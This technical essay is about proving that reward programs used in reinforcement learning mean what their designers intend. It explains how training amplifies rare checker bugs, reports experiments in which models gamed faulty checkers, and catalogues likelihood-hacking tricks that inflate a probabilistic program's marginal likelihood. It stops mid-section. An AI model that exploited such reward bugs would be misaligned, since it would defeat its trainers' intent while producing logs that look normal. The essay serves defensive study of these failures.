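# Verifying that the program computing a reward means what its designers assume

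## Programs that compute rewards, and what it means for one to be correct

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and updating the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, the score long came from a second neural network fitted to human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from Lambert and colleagues' *Tulu 3* (2024), an ordinary program replaces that network. This reward program reads a model's output and returns the number that training maximises. If the program contains a mistake, training still maximises the number it returns. Formal semantics, the mathematical account of what programs mean, makes it possible to prove that some such mistakes cannot occur.

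In each round of RLVR, the model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and generates several outputs. The reward program scores each output, usually 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scoring outputs more probable, and the next round starts from the updated model. Many systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for this update, which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that output's probability.

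*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to natural selection. Kinds of output with above-average reward become more common and the others become rarer, but a kind that the model never produces stays absent.

### Reward programs as interpreters

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) lists three kinds of verifiable reward, which are based on matching a known answer, running generated code, and checking format. Even the simplest kind involves a fair amount of software. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) points out that a typical reward program parses the output, extracts an answer, compares values, runs tests and enforces time limits, and that a model can earn reward from a bug in any of these steps.

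Many reward programs are in effect interpreters of untrusted text. The model under training writes something in a formal language, and the reward program carries it out or checks it:

- The model writes a statistical model; the reward program runs it and returns the log-likelihood it reports for some data.
- The model writes a proof; a proof assistant checks every step and returns 1 if the proof goes through.
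- The model writes code; a test harness executes it and returns 1 if all the tests pass.

An interpreter has to behave properly on every text in its input language. These languages are so large that designers have never looked at most of the texts in them.

### Soundness, completeness and false positives

A specification is a precise statement of what the reward program should accept or compute. A checker is a reward program that only accepts or rejects. It is sound if everything it accepts meets the specification, and complete if it accepts everything that meets the specification. Both properties are claims about all possible inputs. A false positive is an output that the checker accepts although it fails the specification or the intent behind it. A false negative is a good output that the checker rejects. A program whose reward is a number on a scale, such as a likelihood, is correct if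 it returns the specified number on every input.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. But in training, unsound checkers, which accept wrong answers, tend to do more harm than incomplete ones, which reject correct answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums of decimal numbers and deliberately added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. One faulty checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. This only delayed training, because one model switched to Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector with repetitive English words. False positives did more lasting damage. Depending on their pattern, accuracy stalled below its normal level or fell to almost nothing.

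### Why a low error rate says little

Developers often judge a checker by its error rate on a sample of typical outputs. This measures average-case correctness, which is a reasonable guide when the checker errs at random, regardless of what the output contains. Rad and colleagues analyse this case using J, the rate at which the checker accepts right outputs minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In their idealised model, the share of wrong outputs shrinks towards zero whenever J is positive, and noise affects only how fast this happens. Gupta and Joshi (2026), who survey 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers*, add that random errors also lower the final accuracy when there is a fixed training budget or a penalty for straying from the original model.

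Software bugs are rarely random in this sense. A checker that mistakenly accepts an empty answer does so every time, so training can reinforce empty answers.

Suppose a model cannot yet solve a certain prompt, but one in 10,000 of its attempts leaves the answer field empty, and the checker wrongly accepts those and no others. The checker's J is 0.9999, which is close to perfect. A group of 64 samples, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, has only a 0.6% chance of containing an empty answer, and a group without one produces no update because all its rewards are identical. But training draws many groups, and the chance of at least one empty answer is 63% after 10,000 samples and over 99% after 50,000.

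When the model produces an empty answer and the checker accepts it, GRPO reinforces it strongly. Mroueh shows that GRPO's advantage for an accepted output is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of acceptance. If p is one in 10,000, the advantage is about 100. In practice, p is estimated from a group of outputs. If an empty answer is the only accepted output in a group of 64, the estimate is 1/64, so the empty answer gets an advantage of 7.9 and each of the other 63 outputs gets −0.13. How far one such update moves the model depends on the learning rate. If each update doubles the odds of an empty answer, fourteen updates raise its probability from one in 10,000 to 62%. These updates also become more frequent as the probability rises, and once it reaches 1%, nearly half of all groups contain an empty answer. By the end, the checker is wrong about most of the model's outputs even though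 its code hasn't changed.

The example assumes that the model has no honest way to earn the reward. If it already solved the prompt half the time, the empty answers would make up only one accepted output in 5,000, and training would probably favor the honest solutions, because in the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the most common of several equally rewarded kinds of output ends up dominating. Egashira and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice when rare triggers that accompanied bad arithmetic faded during training. So a rare false positive may not take over, and it is most dangerous on hard prompts, where honest successes are also rare.

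Resampling without any training has the same problem. If correct answers and false positives each occur once in 10,000 attempts, half of the accepted outputs are wrong, no matter how many attempts the model makes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work on code benchmarks that found this limit.

The planted-error experiments also show that a checker with a lower error rate can be worse for training. Egashira and colleagues built one checker that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the truth, and a second that accepted near misses on only one side. The second made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but training against it went worse, apparently because it pushed the model steadily towards overestimates or underestimates. In another run, the checker accepted any output containing the word "python". The model began writing imitation code with arbitrary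 numbers as results, and Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

Selection alone can cause this kind of harm. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, M and Karmakar (2026) sampled N short programs for a task and kept the one that a checker scored highest. When the checker ran the programs, true scores rose from 0.079 at N = 1 to 0.831 at N = 2,048. When the checker was a simple regression based only on which symbols the programs contained, true scores peaked near N = 512 and then dropped to 0.104. In a much larger space of programs, scores under the regression flattened out but did not drop. The regression is also a far cruder checker than a program with one bug.

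Rewards alone can be enough to find a false positive, without access to the checker's source code. Ray wrote deliberately buggy checkers for arithmetic answers and for structured tool calls, and gave a search procedure only the rewards as feedback. The search found an exploit within four queries in all 100 trials for each type of checker. It drew on a fixed pool of candidate outputs, which made exploits easy to find, but RLVR supplies the same kind of feedback and far more of it.

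Could developers watch the training run and catch the problem there? Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record alone cannot settle the matter. They assume a checker with no false negatives and sort outputs into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). The expected reward depends only on the combined probability of G and H. If the accepted errors were secretly correct, every prompt, output, verdict and gradient in the log would have the same distribution, so no monitor that reads only the log can tell the two situations apart. Moya and colleagues also derive when the share q of errors among accepted outputs grows:

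(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here s_X is the gradient of the log-probability of group X, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that group more likely. The first term is positive when the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours errors over correct outputs. The second is never negative, and for given gradients it increases with q, so errors that have gained ground find it easier to gain more. (The condition describes one moment of training and can stop holding later.)

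Breaking the deadlock requires information about correctness from outside the training loop. Moya and colleagues get it from audits, in which someone determines the true verdict on a sample of accepted outputs. A proof of soundness also provides outside information, and it is stronger because it shows that H is empty. This is worst-case correctness, which holds for whatever output training favours.

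### Meanings, and proofs about programs nobody has written

Testing cannot establish worst-case correctness because there are infinitely many possible inputs. Ray's stricter checkers made no false positives on the generated cases, but Ray notes that this is not a formal proof. To prove something about every text a reward program might receive, one first needs a mathematical definition of what each text means.

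Denotational semantics provides one. It assigns each program a mathematical object as its meaning, and it builds the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts. Take a tiny language whose expressions are the numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on, variables such as x and y, and anything that + or × can form from two smaller expressions. The meaning of an expression e, written ⟦e⟧, is a function that takes values for the variables and returns a number. One rule covers each construct. A numeral means its number, a variable means its current value, and

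⟦e₁ + e₂⟧ = ⟦e₁⟧ + ⟦e₂⟧

with a matching rule for ×. The plus sign on the left is a mark in a program text, while the one on the right is addition. With x = 3 and y = 4, the rules give (x + 2) × y the meaning 20.

Suppose that the value of an expression serves as a reward, and that the designers need it never to be negative. No one can check every expression, but there are only four ways to form one. Numerals are non-negative, and so are variables if their values are. If two expressions are non-negative, so are their sum and product. These four checks prove the claim for every expression in the language, by induction on program structure.

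The method also shows what to leave out of a language. If the language included subtraction, the proof would need a fifth check, which would fail because 2 and 5 are non-negative but 2 − 5 is not. The designers could then drop subtraction or restrict its use. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language of statistical models. It removes or restricts the constructs that let a program inflate its own reported likelihood, and proves by induction that no well-typed program in the remaining language can do so. The paper's experiments support using a proof rather than a spot check. Fewer than 1% of the programs from untrained models contained such an exploit, so a spot check could miss it, but exploits appeared by the fifth step of both training runs.

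### Three gaps between what designers want and what runs

A theorem of this sort covers one of the three steps between what a designer wants and the reward computed in a training run. Each step needs a different kind of evidence.

The intent gap is the difference between what the designers want and what the specification states. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the term for the distance between informal requirements and what a program precisely does, and regards translating intent into checkable specifications as the central problem. No proof can close this gap, because what the designers want is not a mathematical object. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out that whatever the specification misses is probably also missing from the user's written description, so comparing the two will not reveal it. Evidence that the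 specification matches the intent has to come from people who review it and try it on cases where they know the right verdict. Training can also expose weak specifications, but it rewards programs that exploit them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, RLVR raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from programs that satisfied weak specifications without solving the intended task.

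The semantic gap is between the specification and the mathematical meaning of the reward computation. Both are mathematical, so a proof can close the gap completely. In the toy language, the specification was "never negative", the meaning was the function ⟦e⟧, and the induction proved that ⟦e⟧ satisfies the specification.

The implementation gap is the difference between a program's mathematical meaning and what the running code computes. The toy theorem is about whole numbers of any size, but many machines store them in 64 bits, where 2⁶² + 2⁶² can wrap around to a large negative number. The reward is then wrong even though the proof is valid. Closing this gap requires a second proof, showing that the interpreter computes what the semantics prescribes. Without one, designers have to rely on testing and bounds on numerical error, which bring back some of the average-case uncertainty. Karwowski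 and colleagues leave this gap open, and name numerical overflow as a failure that their type system cannot prevent.

The trusted base of a guarantee is everything outside the guarantee that must work correctly for it to hold. For the toy theorem, this includes the interpreter, the compiler that translated it and the hardware that runs it. A proof that the interpreter follows the semantics would replace the interpreter in the trusted base with the software that checked the proof. This is an improvement when the checking software is smaller and better examined than the interpreter, which is why proof assistants confine the final check to a small core called the proof kernel. M and Karmakar compare this kernel to the small trusted core of a secure computer system.

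## What a probabilistic program with soft conditioning means

A likelihood reward comes from running a probabilistic program, which is an ordinary program with extra instructions for drawing random values and taking data into account. Statisticians write such programs in languages like Stan and PyMC to describe how they think their data arose. Specifying the reward requires defining what such a program means. In the toy arithmetic language, an expression's meaning was a function that returned one number. That is not enough for a probabilistic program, because it can return many different values and some of its runs count for more than others.

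### Three instructions and a weight

Each run of a probabilistic program carries a weight, which starts at 1. Three instructions matter:

- sample(D) draws a random value from the distribution D and leaves the weight alone.
- observe(y, D) multiplies the weight by the density of D at the data point y. For a discrete distribution, the density is just the probability of y.
- score(r) multiplies the weight by r, which can be any non-negative number.

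Reweighting runs like this is known as soft conditioning. Hard conditioning either keeps a run or discards it, which amounts to score(1) or score(0).

Take a coin with an unknown bias p, the probability that a flip gives 1. The following program treats all biases as equally plausible and takes three flips into account:

```
let p = sample(uniform(0, 1)) in
observe(y1, bernoulli(p));
observe(y2, bernoulli(p));
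observe(y3, bernoulli(p));
return(p)
```

Suppose the data are (1, 1, 0). A run that draws p = 0.6 ends with weight 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, and a run that draws p = 0.9 ends with 0.081.

Each weight is the probability that a run would survive if the program, instead of multiplying weights, flipped three simulated coins with bias p and discarded the run unless they came out as 1, 1, 0. For a run with p = 0.6, that probability is 0.144. Staton's tutorial chapter *Probabilistic Programs as Measures* describes both methods and explains why discarding runs fails for continuous data. In one example, buses arrive at random, three per hour at weekends and ten per hour on weekdays, and someone who has forgotten what day it is sees a gap of 15 minutes. A simulated gap will almost never be exactly 15 minutes, so almost no run would survive. The weighted version instead uses the density of the gap,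 which is 1.42 at the weekend rate and 0.82 at the weekday rate. A density can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.

### From weighted runs to Z(y)

Once all the random draws in a run are fixed, the program computes one result and one weight. Borgström, Dal Lago and colleagues (2015) built a semantics on this observation in *A Lambda-Calculus Foundation for Universal Probabilistic Programming*, where they call the list of draws a trace. One of their examples counts how many flips of a fair coin come before the first head, where a draw below 0.5 means heads. The trace 0.7, 0.8, 0.3 gives the result 2 with weight 1. Every trace that returns a number has weight 1 in this program, even though small counts are much more likely than large ones. Small counts are more likely because more of the space of traces leads to them, and their probabilities appear only after integrating over all traces.

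Integration turns the weighted runs into a measure, an assignment of non-negative weight to sets of results. If ω stands for the random draws, the measure of a set U is

μ(U) = ∫ [result(ω) ∈ U] · weight(ω) dω

where the bracket is 1 if the result lies in U and 0 otherwise. (Here ω consists of uniform random numbers, as in Staton's chapter. Borgström and colleagues allow other draws and include their densities in the weight.) For the coin with data (1, 1, 0), the weight that goes to biases between a and b is the integral of p²(1 − p) from a to b. Biases above one half get 11/192, or about 0.057.

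The marginal likelihood Z(y) is the weight of all results together:

Z(1, 1, 0) = ∫₀¹ p²(1 − p) dp = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

The reward is the natural logarithm of Z, about −2.48 nats. In this example, Z is also the probability that the program would produce exactly these three flips if it simulated them. For most programs the integral is not this simple, so the reward program must approximate Z.

The same calculation works for all eight possible datasets, and only the number of ones matters:

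| Ones in the data | Datasets | Z for each | log Z | Sum of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | −1.39 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/12 | −2.48 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 | −2.48 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | −1.39 | 1/4 |

The total is one because, for any fixed p, the weights for the eight datasets are the probabilities of the eight possible outcomes of three flips, and averaging over p doesn't change their sum.

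Because this total is fixed, a genuine model can raise its likelihood on some datasets only by lowering it on others, which makes the likelihood a sensible reward. For example, a program that assumes a fair coin has Z = 1/8 for every dataset, or log Z = −2.08 nats. Its likelihood is higher than the uniform-bias program's on the six mixed datasets and lower on (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

### What division by Z hides

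People who write probabilistic programs by hand usually want the posterior distribution, which gives the probabilities of the results given the data. They get it by dividing the measure by its total. For the coin, the posterior probability of a bias above one half is 11/192 divided by 1/12, which is 11/16.

Adding the line score(100) to the program multiplies the weight of every run by 100, and therefore the total weight too, so the posterior stays the same. But Z(1, 1, 0) rises from 1/12 to 100/12, and the reward rises from −2.48 to +2.12 nats. The factor could depend on the data, and the posterior for each dataset would still not change. Checking only posteriors will not reveal the added factor, and neither will running most inference algorithms, because they are designed to work with weights known only up to a constant. A semantics for likelihood rewards therefore has to assign the program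 the measure before division, which is unnormalised because its total need not be one.

Some measures of this kind do not describe a statistical model. *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (Jacobs, 2021) distinguishes two attitudes. A pragmatist regards a probabilistic program as a convenient way to write down a likelihood function, and blames the programmer if the function makes no sense. A purist wants every program to express a structured model and every `observe` to be conditioning in the sense of probability theory. The pragmatist's position is reasonable as long as a well-meaning person writes the program, but it is much harder to defend when an optimiser writes it and the likelihood function is the reward.

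Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, concludes that soft-conditioned programs are best understood as defining unnormalised measures, and that only a restricted part of the language has a statistical reading. One reason is that observe and score can each be expressed using the other. By definition, observe(y, D) scores by the density of D at y. Conversely, an exponential distribution with rate r has density r at zero, so observing the constant 0 from it has the same effect as score(r). Saad gives a second construction using a normal distribution. The text of a program therefore doesn't determine which statistical problem it stands for, and banning the word "score" achieves little if programmers can still choose constants to observe.

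### When Z is zero or infinite

Division by Z fails if Z is zero or infinite, and both can happen. Z is zero when the data are impossible under the program, for example if someone claims to have seen −42 buses. It can also be zero when a sensible question is asked in the wrong way. In one of Saad's examples, a program draws x and y uniformly between 0 and 1 and then requires 2x − y to be exactly 0. The posterior makes sense mathematically as a uniform distribution along a line segment, but a random draw almost never lands on that segment, so almost every run gets weight zero.

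No algorithm can decide in general whether Z is zero. Staton's chapter shows this with a program that tosses a coin until it lands heads, then conditions on a given Turing machine halting after exactly k steps, where k is the number of tosses. The program's Z is positive if and only if the machine halts.

A program's total weight can be infinite when its weights grow as fast as the probabilities shrink. A program in Staton, Yang and colleagues (2016), *Semantics for probabilistic programming*, draws x from an exponential distribution with rate 1, whose density is e⁻ˣ, and then multiplies the run's weight by eˣ. The two factors cancel, so the total weight is the integral of 1 over all positive numbers, which is infinite.

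Z can be infinite even without an explicit score. In Staton's chapter, an astronomer measures the distance between two stars with a device that grows more precise the longer it runs, but breaks down after an hour on average. The measurement equals the true distance exactly. Long running times are improbable, but they make the perfect measurement so much more likely that Z is infinite. If the measurement had been slightly off, Z would have been finite. Staton points out that such datasets have probability zero if the data come from the program's model.

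That is reassuring for an honest modeller but less so for a reward, because the data in a training run come from another source and the program's author can choose its constants. Saad gives an example where Z is infinite only when the data point is exactly 0, which is common in rounded measurements.

Borgström and colleagues avoid infinite totals by allowing only scores above 0 and up to 1, so no program's total weight can exceed 1. This restriction also rules out scoring directly by a density such as 1.42. It still doesn't guarantee a genuine model, because a program that ignores the three coin flips and leaves every weight at 1 has Z = 1 for each of the eight datasets.

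Staton and colleagues allow all non-negative scores and add an instruction, norm, that divides by the normalizing constant Z. It returns the posterior and Z, or one of two error values if Z is zero or infinite. In one of their examples Z is 2.75, which is legitimate because the data point is continuous, so its densities (here 5 and 2) can exceed 1. A positive log-likelihood on continuous data therefore doesn't prove cheating.

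### Building the meaning from the parts

A denotational semantics must also give a meaning to fragments of programs. The fragment observe(y1, bernoulli(p)) has no measure until p has a value, so its meaning has to be a family of measures, called a kernel, with one measure for each value of its variables.

A kernel k from a space X to a space Y takes a point x in X and a set U of outcomes in Y and returns a weight k(x, U) between 0 and infinity. For each fixed x it must be a measure on Y, and for each fixed U it must be a measurable function of x, so that it can be integrated. The kernel is finite if a single constant c exceeds k(x, Y) for every x. It is s-finite if it is the sum of countably many finite kernels.

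Finite kernels are not enough to interpret score. The kernel for score(r) puts weight r on a single outcome, and r can be arbitrarily large, so no constant bounds the weight for all r. The kernel is still s-finite, because it is the sum of one bounded kernel for r between 0 and 1, another for r between 1 and 2, and so on.

With kernels as meanings, each construct needs only a short rule:

- return(t) puts weight 1 on the value of t.
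- sample(D) has the distribution D as its meaning.
- observe(y, D) puts a weight equal to the density of D at y on a single dummy outcome.
- score(r) puts weight r on the same dummy outcome.
- let x = t in u combines two fragments by integration.

Written out, with γ for the values of the other variables, the rule for let is

⟦let x = t in u⟧(γ, V) = ∫ ⟦u⟧(γ, x, V) ⟦t⟧(γ, dx)

In words, we add up the weight u gives to V for each value x that t might return, in proportion to the weight t gives to x. In the coin program, the three observations contribute the factors p, p and 1 − p, and the outer let integrates their product over p. The result is again 1/12, now derived from the program text by fixed rules.

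### Why s-finiteness matters

If two lines of a program don't depend on each other, swapping them should not change its meaning. When let is interpreted as integration, swapping the lines swaps the order of two integrals, which changes the result for some measures. Staton's chapter gives an example with the counting measure on the real numbers, which puts weight 1 on every number. The program draws r uniformly between 0 and 1 and s from the counting measure, and we want the total weight where r = s. If r is drawn first, exactly one s matches it, so the total is 1. If s is drawn first, r has probability 0 of matching it, so the total is 0.

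For finite measures and non-negative functions, Tonelli's theorem lets us swap the order of integration. An s-finite measure is a countable sum of finite measures, and a countable sum of non-negative terms can move in or out of an integral. We can therefore split two s-finite measures into finite pieces, swap the integrals for each pair of pieces, and add up the results. This argument does not cover the counting measure on an uncountable set, because no countable sum of finite measures gives positive mass to each of uncountably many points.

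It took researchers a while to find the right class of measures. Staton and colleagues remarked in 2016 that they could not simply use all measures, because of this problem with swapping. Before their work, researchers usually defined the meaning of an expressive probabilistic program as the simulation algorithm that ran it. Staton and colleagues instead defined it as a probability distribution over pairs of a score and a result. This works, but it distinguishes programs that ought to be equal. For example, drawing x from Beta(1, 3) and scoring by x gives every set of results the same weight as scoring by 1/4 and drawing x from Beta(2, 3). The two programs have different distributions over pairs, so they state the equation only after applying norm to both sides.

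Staton's *Commutative semantics for probabilistic programming* (2017) returns to unnormalised measures and proves that the ones that arise from programs are s-finite, so independent lines can be reordered after all. Vákár and Ong's *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels* (2018) describes this class as little studied until then and develops much of its basic theory. The better-known σ-finite measures, for which the space can be divided into countably many pieces of finite weight, do not cover every program. If a program with infinite total weight discards its result and returns a fixed value, all that weight sits on a single point, which cannot be divided.

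Reordering matters for rewards as well as for compilers. Showing that the coin program's eight likelihoods sum to one involved moving a sum over datasets inside an integral over p. With continuous data, the sum becomes a second integral, and swapping the two integrals needs Tonelli's theorem for s-finite measures. For this reason, Karwowski and colleagues use s-finite kernels in the proof about their restricted modelling language.

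Proof assistants have since checked much of this theory. According to *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025), Affeldt, Cohen and Saito formalised finite, s-finite and σ-finite kernels in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly named Coq, along with Markov kernels, whose total is always one. Hirata, Minamide and Sato formalised all of these except σ-finite kernels in Isabelle. They also formalised quasi-Borel spaces, which extend the theory to programs that pass functions as values. Both teams were mainly interested in the semantics of probabilistic languages, whereas the kernels in Mathlib, the mathematical library of the proof assistant Lean, serve probability theory in general.

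In terms of the three gaps, this work strengthens proofs about what programs mean, but it doesn't show that PyMC or Stan computes that meaning. Tassarotti and Tristan's ProbCompCert (2023), which Karwowski and colleagues mention, comes closer by formally verifying a subset of Stan.

### Densities have units

For continuous data, Z(y) depends on a base measure, which the program text usually leaves out. The base measure assigns a size to each set of possible data, and a density is an amount of probability per unit of that size, such as per centimetre. The natural base measure is counting for discrete data and length for real numbers, but length depends on the unit.

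Suppose a model predicts heights. A density of 0.02 per centimetre is the same as 2 per metre, but using metres raises the log-likelihood by log 100, about 4.6 nats, for each data point. With 50 heights, switching from centimetres to metres adds about 230 nats. This does no harm if all programs are scored on the same data in the same unit, since every score rises equally. But if one program receives centimetres and divides by 100 before it observes them, only its score rises, even though its predictions are no better.

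Karwowski and colleagues therefore fix one base measure for each type of data: counting for discrete types, length for real numbers, and combinations of these for compound types. This makes Z(y) a definite number, provided that the density is also definite. Saad points out that changing a density at a single point doesn't change the distribution, because a single point has length zero. The set of all numbers with one decimal place also has length zero. If programs could define their own densities, a program could use one that is very high at exactly those numbers. That density would still integrate to one, but it would give an enormous likelihood to data rounded to one decimal place. Using fixed formulas for the standard distributions prevents this.

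### Jacobs's paradoxes

The choice of units causes a more serious problem when some runs of a program observe more data than others. Jacobs gives a program that draws a height h from a normal distribution with mean 1.7 metres and standard deviation 0.5. It then flips a fair coin and, only if the coin lands heads, observes a measurement of 2.0 metres with an error of 0.1. In Anglican, a probabilistic language, the estimated mean height was about 1.81 metres. After Jacobs converted every number in the program to centimetres, the estimate was about 170 centimetres instead of 181.

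The runs that observe the measurement have a weight per metre or per centimetre, while the others have a plain weight of 1. Adding the two makes no more sense than adding a length to a number. The effect on Z is easy to calculate, and it is worth comparing with an honest program that observes the measurement in every run:

| Unit | log Z, every run observes | log Z, half the runs observe | Mean height, half the runs observe |
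|---|---|---|---|
| Centimetres | −5.02 | −0.69 | 1.70 m |
| Metres | −0.42 | −0.19 | 1.81 m |
| Kilometres | 6.49 | 5.80 | 1.99 m |

Changing the unit shifts the honest program's log-likelihood by a constant and leaves its posterior the same. The branching program's log-likelihood shifts by a different amount, so which program gets the higher reward depends on the unit. In centimetres, skipping the measurement half the time raises the reward by more than 4 nats. The branching program is not a proper model of the measurement in any unit, because the runs that skip the measurement give every possible value the same weight, and the total weight over all values is infinite.

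Jacobs describes two more paradoxes. In one, a coin flip decides whether the program observes a height or a weight, so the program adds densities per metre to densities per kilogram. In the other, which needs no branches, a program draws a sound level in decibels and observes that a second random level equals it. Rewriting both levels as energies, which are exponentials of the decibel values, changes the answer. The factor that converts a density over decibels to a density over energies depends on the level, which varies from run to run, so it doesn't cancel.

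To fix this, Jacobs proposes observing small intervals instead of exact values. The programmer gives each interval a width in the appropriate unit, and the language computes what happens as all widths shrink to zero together. It attaches a power of an infinitely small number ε to each weight and, when adding weights, keeps only the terms with the lowest power. In the height program, only the runs with a measurement have a factor of ε, so they drop out, and the mean height is 1.7 metres whichever unit the program uses. This agrees with elementary probability, since the chance of measuring exactly 2.0 metres is zero.

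The remedy fixes posteriors, but it would make a bad reward. The program that always observes now has an infinitely small total weight, while the program that observes only half the time has a total of one half. Any program that sometimes ignores continuous data would score higher than every program that always uses it.

Saad objects to the limits on other grounds. Saad considers a shrinking sequence of events E₁, E₂, and so on, each with positive probability, that converges to an event E with probability zero. Jacobs's rule gives E a conditional probability of 0, because E has probability zero within each Eₙ. But the rule gives every Eₙ a conditional probability of 1, and a probability distribution would have to give E the limit of these values, which is 1. So the conditional probabilities the rule assigns need not form a distribution over all events.

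Mismatched base measures can also produce wrong answers when the data have positive probability. In another of Saad's examples, a program flips a fair coin to decide whether to observe the value 1 from a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 or from a second fair coin. The weights are 1 and 1/2, which gives the second coin a posterior probability of 1/3. The correct answer is 1, because the uniform distribution produces exactly 1 with probability 0. One branch measures the data by length and the other by counting, so their weights are not comparable. Karwowski and colleagues prevent this mixture by giving each data point a single type with a single base measure. Requiring both branches to use the same data excludes the height program.

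Saad's own solution is disintegration, which splits a joint distribution of hidden values and data into a distribution of the data and a conditional distribution of the hidden values for each dataset. The distribution of the data therefore has total probability one from the start. Saad develops the mathematics for programs with loops, branches and mixed types of data, but leaves building a language to others.

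## Likelihood rewards and programs whose data distribution does not sum to one

The marginal likelihood Z(y) is an attractive reward for a language model that writes statistical models. It requires no reference answer, and it can compare programs that share nothing but the data they describe. If a program's likelihoods sum to one over all datasets, the reward also discourages needless flexibility.

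There is a mathematical argument for it too. Suppose the data come from a distribution with density h, and an honest program gives them the density q. The program's expected reward is

E[log q(y)] = E[log h(y)] − KL(h ‖ q)

The first term on the right is the same for every program. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals h and positive otherwise. As Karwowski and colleagues point out, a program that maximises this reward therefore comes as close as possible to the true distribution. This argument requires q to sum to one.

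Several systems already choose among machine-written models by likelihood. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, asks a language model for about a thousand Stan programs from one plain-language description, estimates the marginal likelihood of each, and averages their predictions with weights proportional to it. In one test, using 22 days of data on whether it rained, an equal-weight average gave a 57% chance of rain on the next day. The weighted average gave 79%, because it was dominated by a single program that captured dependence over several days. In a polling problem, one of 568 working programs received essentially all the weight. Such concentration is desirable if the likelihoods are genuine. But a program whose log-likelihood is wrongly raised by 9.21 nats has its weight multiplied by 10,000, so it could determine the result alone.

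*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) similarly uses marginal likelihoods to weight a pool of programs in NumPyro, another probabilistic language. In *AutoStan* (2026), a coding agent edits a Stan file and keeps or reverts each change depending on how well the program predicts held-out data. *RefineStat* (2025) adds diagnostic checks on the inference before comparing programs on held-out data. None of these systems trains its language model to raise the score. Karwowski and colleagues argue that once a model is trained that way, its programs can no longer be presumed benign.

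### The attacker and the definition

Karwowski and colleagues describe the situation as a game between a challenger, who holds the data and computes the score, and an attacker, who writes programs:

1. The challenger fixes the names and types of the data variables. The attacker receives some training data and example inputs, such as the values of x in a regression of y on x.
2. The attacker returns a program that passes the language's type checker.
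3. The challenger chooses inputs, draws new data y, runs the program and computes log Z(y).
4. The game outputs the program and its score.

The code that computes the score runs the attacker's program, and that program determines its own weights. A program that multiplies every weight by 100 gains 4.6 nats on any data, so the attack works even though the attacker never sees the held-out test data and cannot change the scoring code.

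A program commits likelihood hacking if, for at least one choice of the inputs, its total data mass

M = ∫ Z(y) dλ(y)

differs from one. Here λ is the base measure, so the integral is a sum for discrete data. One bad choice of inputs is enough because a trained model could learn to steer towards it.

The definition depends on what the program does with all possible data, not on the author's intent or the score on the actual data. A statistician who gives a slope a flat prior over all real numbers, as is common in Stan, also writes a program that meets the definition, because its M is infinite.

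### How much mass each trick adds

The simplest tricks multiply every likelihood by a constant. The paper's formal language lets a program observe y from the sum of two distributions. If both are the same Gaussian, every density doubles, so M is 2 and the reward rises by 0.69 nats. A proper mixture would halve each density before adding them, which keeps M at 1. One PyMC program from the experiments added −log(10⁻⁴) − log(1 − 10⁻⁴), about 9.21 nats, to the log-weight of every run, so its M is about 10,000.

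Observing the same data point twice is less predictable, because it squares the density. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

M = ∫ N(y; μ, σ)² dy = 1/(2σ√π)

M is 0.28 when σ is 1 and 2.8 when σ is 0.1. It doesn't depend on the mean μ, so it stays the same if μ depends on an unknown slope and the program averages over slopes. M does depend on the unit, whereas an honest program has M = 1 in any unit. A σ of 0.1 metres gives 2.8, but the same σ written as 10 centimetres gives 0.028.

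For a binary point with probability p of being 1, double observation gives

M = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

which can never exceed one. With all biases equally plausible, M is 2/3. If the coin program from the previous section observed all three of its flips twice, M would fall to 12/35, and the log-likelihood of (1, 1, 0) would fall from −2.48 to −4.65 nats.

A program can also read the data before it observes them. One generated program converted each flip to log-odds, divided by a positive number and converted back. The log-odds of 0 and 1 are minus and plus infinity, which the division leaves unchanged, so the program used each flip's own value as the probability for predicting it. Mathematically, Z is 1 for all eight datasets and M is 8.

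| Change to an honest program | M | log M |
|---|---|---|
| Add a density to itself | 2 | 0.69 |
| Add a constant 9.21 nats | about 10,000 | 9.21 |
| Observe a Gaussian point twice, σ = 1 | 0.28 | −1.27 |
| Observe a Gaussian point twice, σ = 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.04 |
| Observe one binary point twice, uniform bias | 2/3 | −0.41 |
| Set the probabilities of three flips from the flips | 8 | 2.08 |

The last column matters because any program with a positive, finite M has an honest counterpart q(y) = Z(y)/M, and

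log Z(y) = log M + log q(y)

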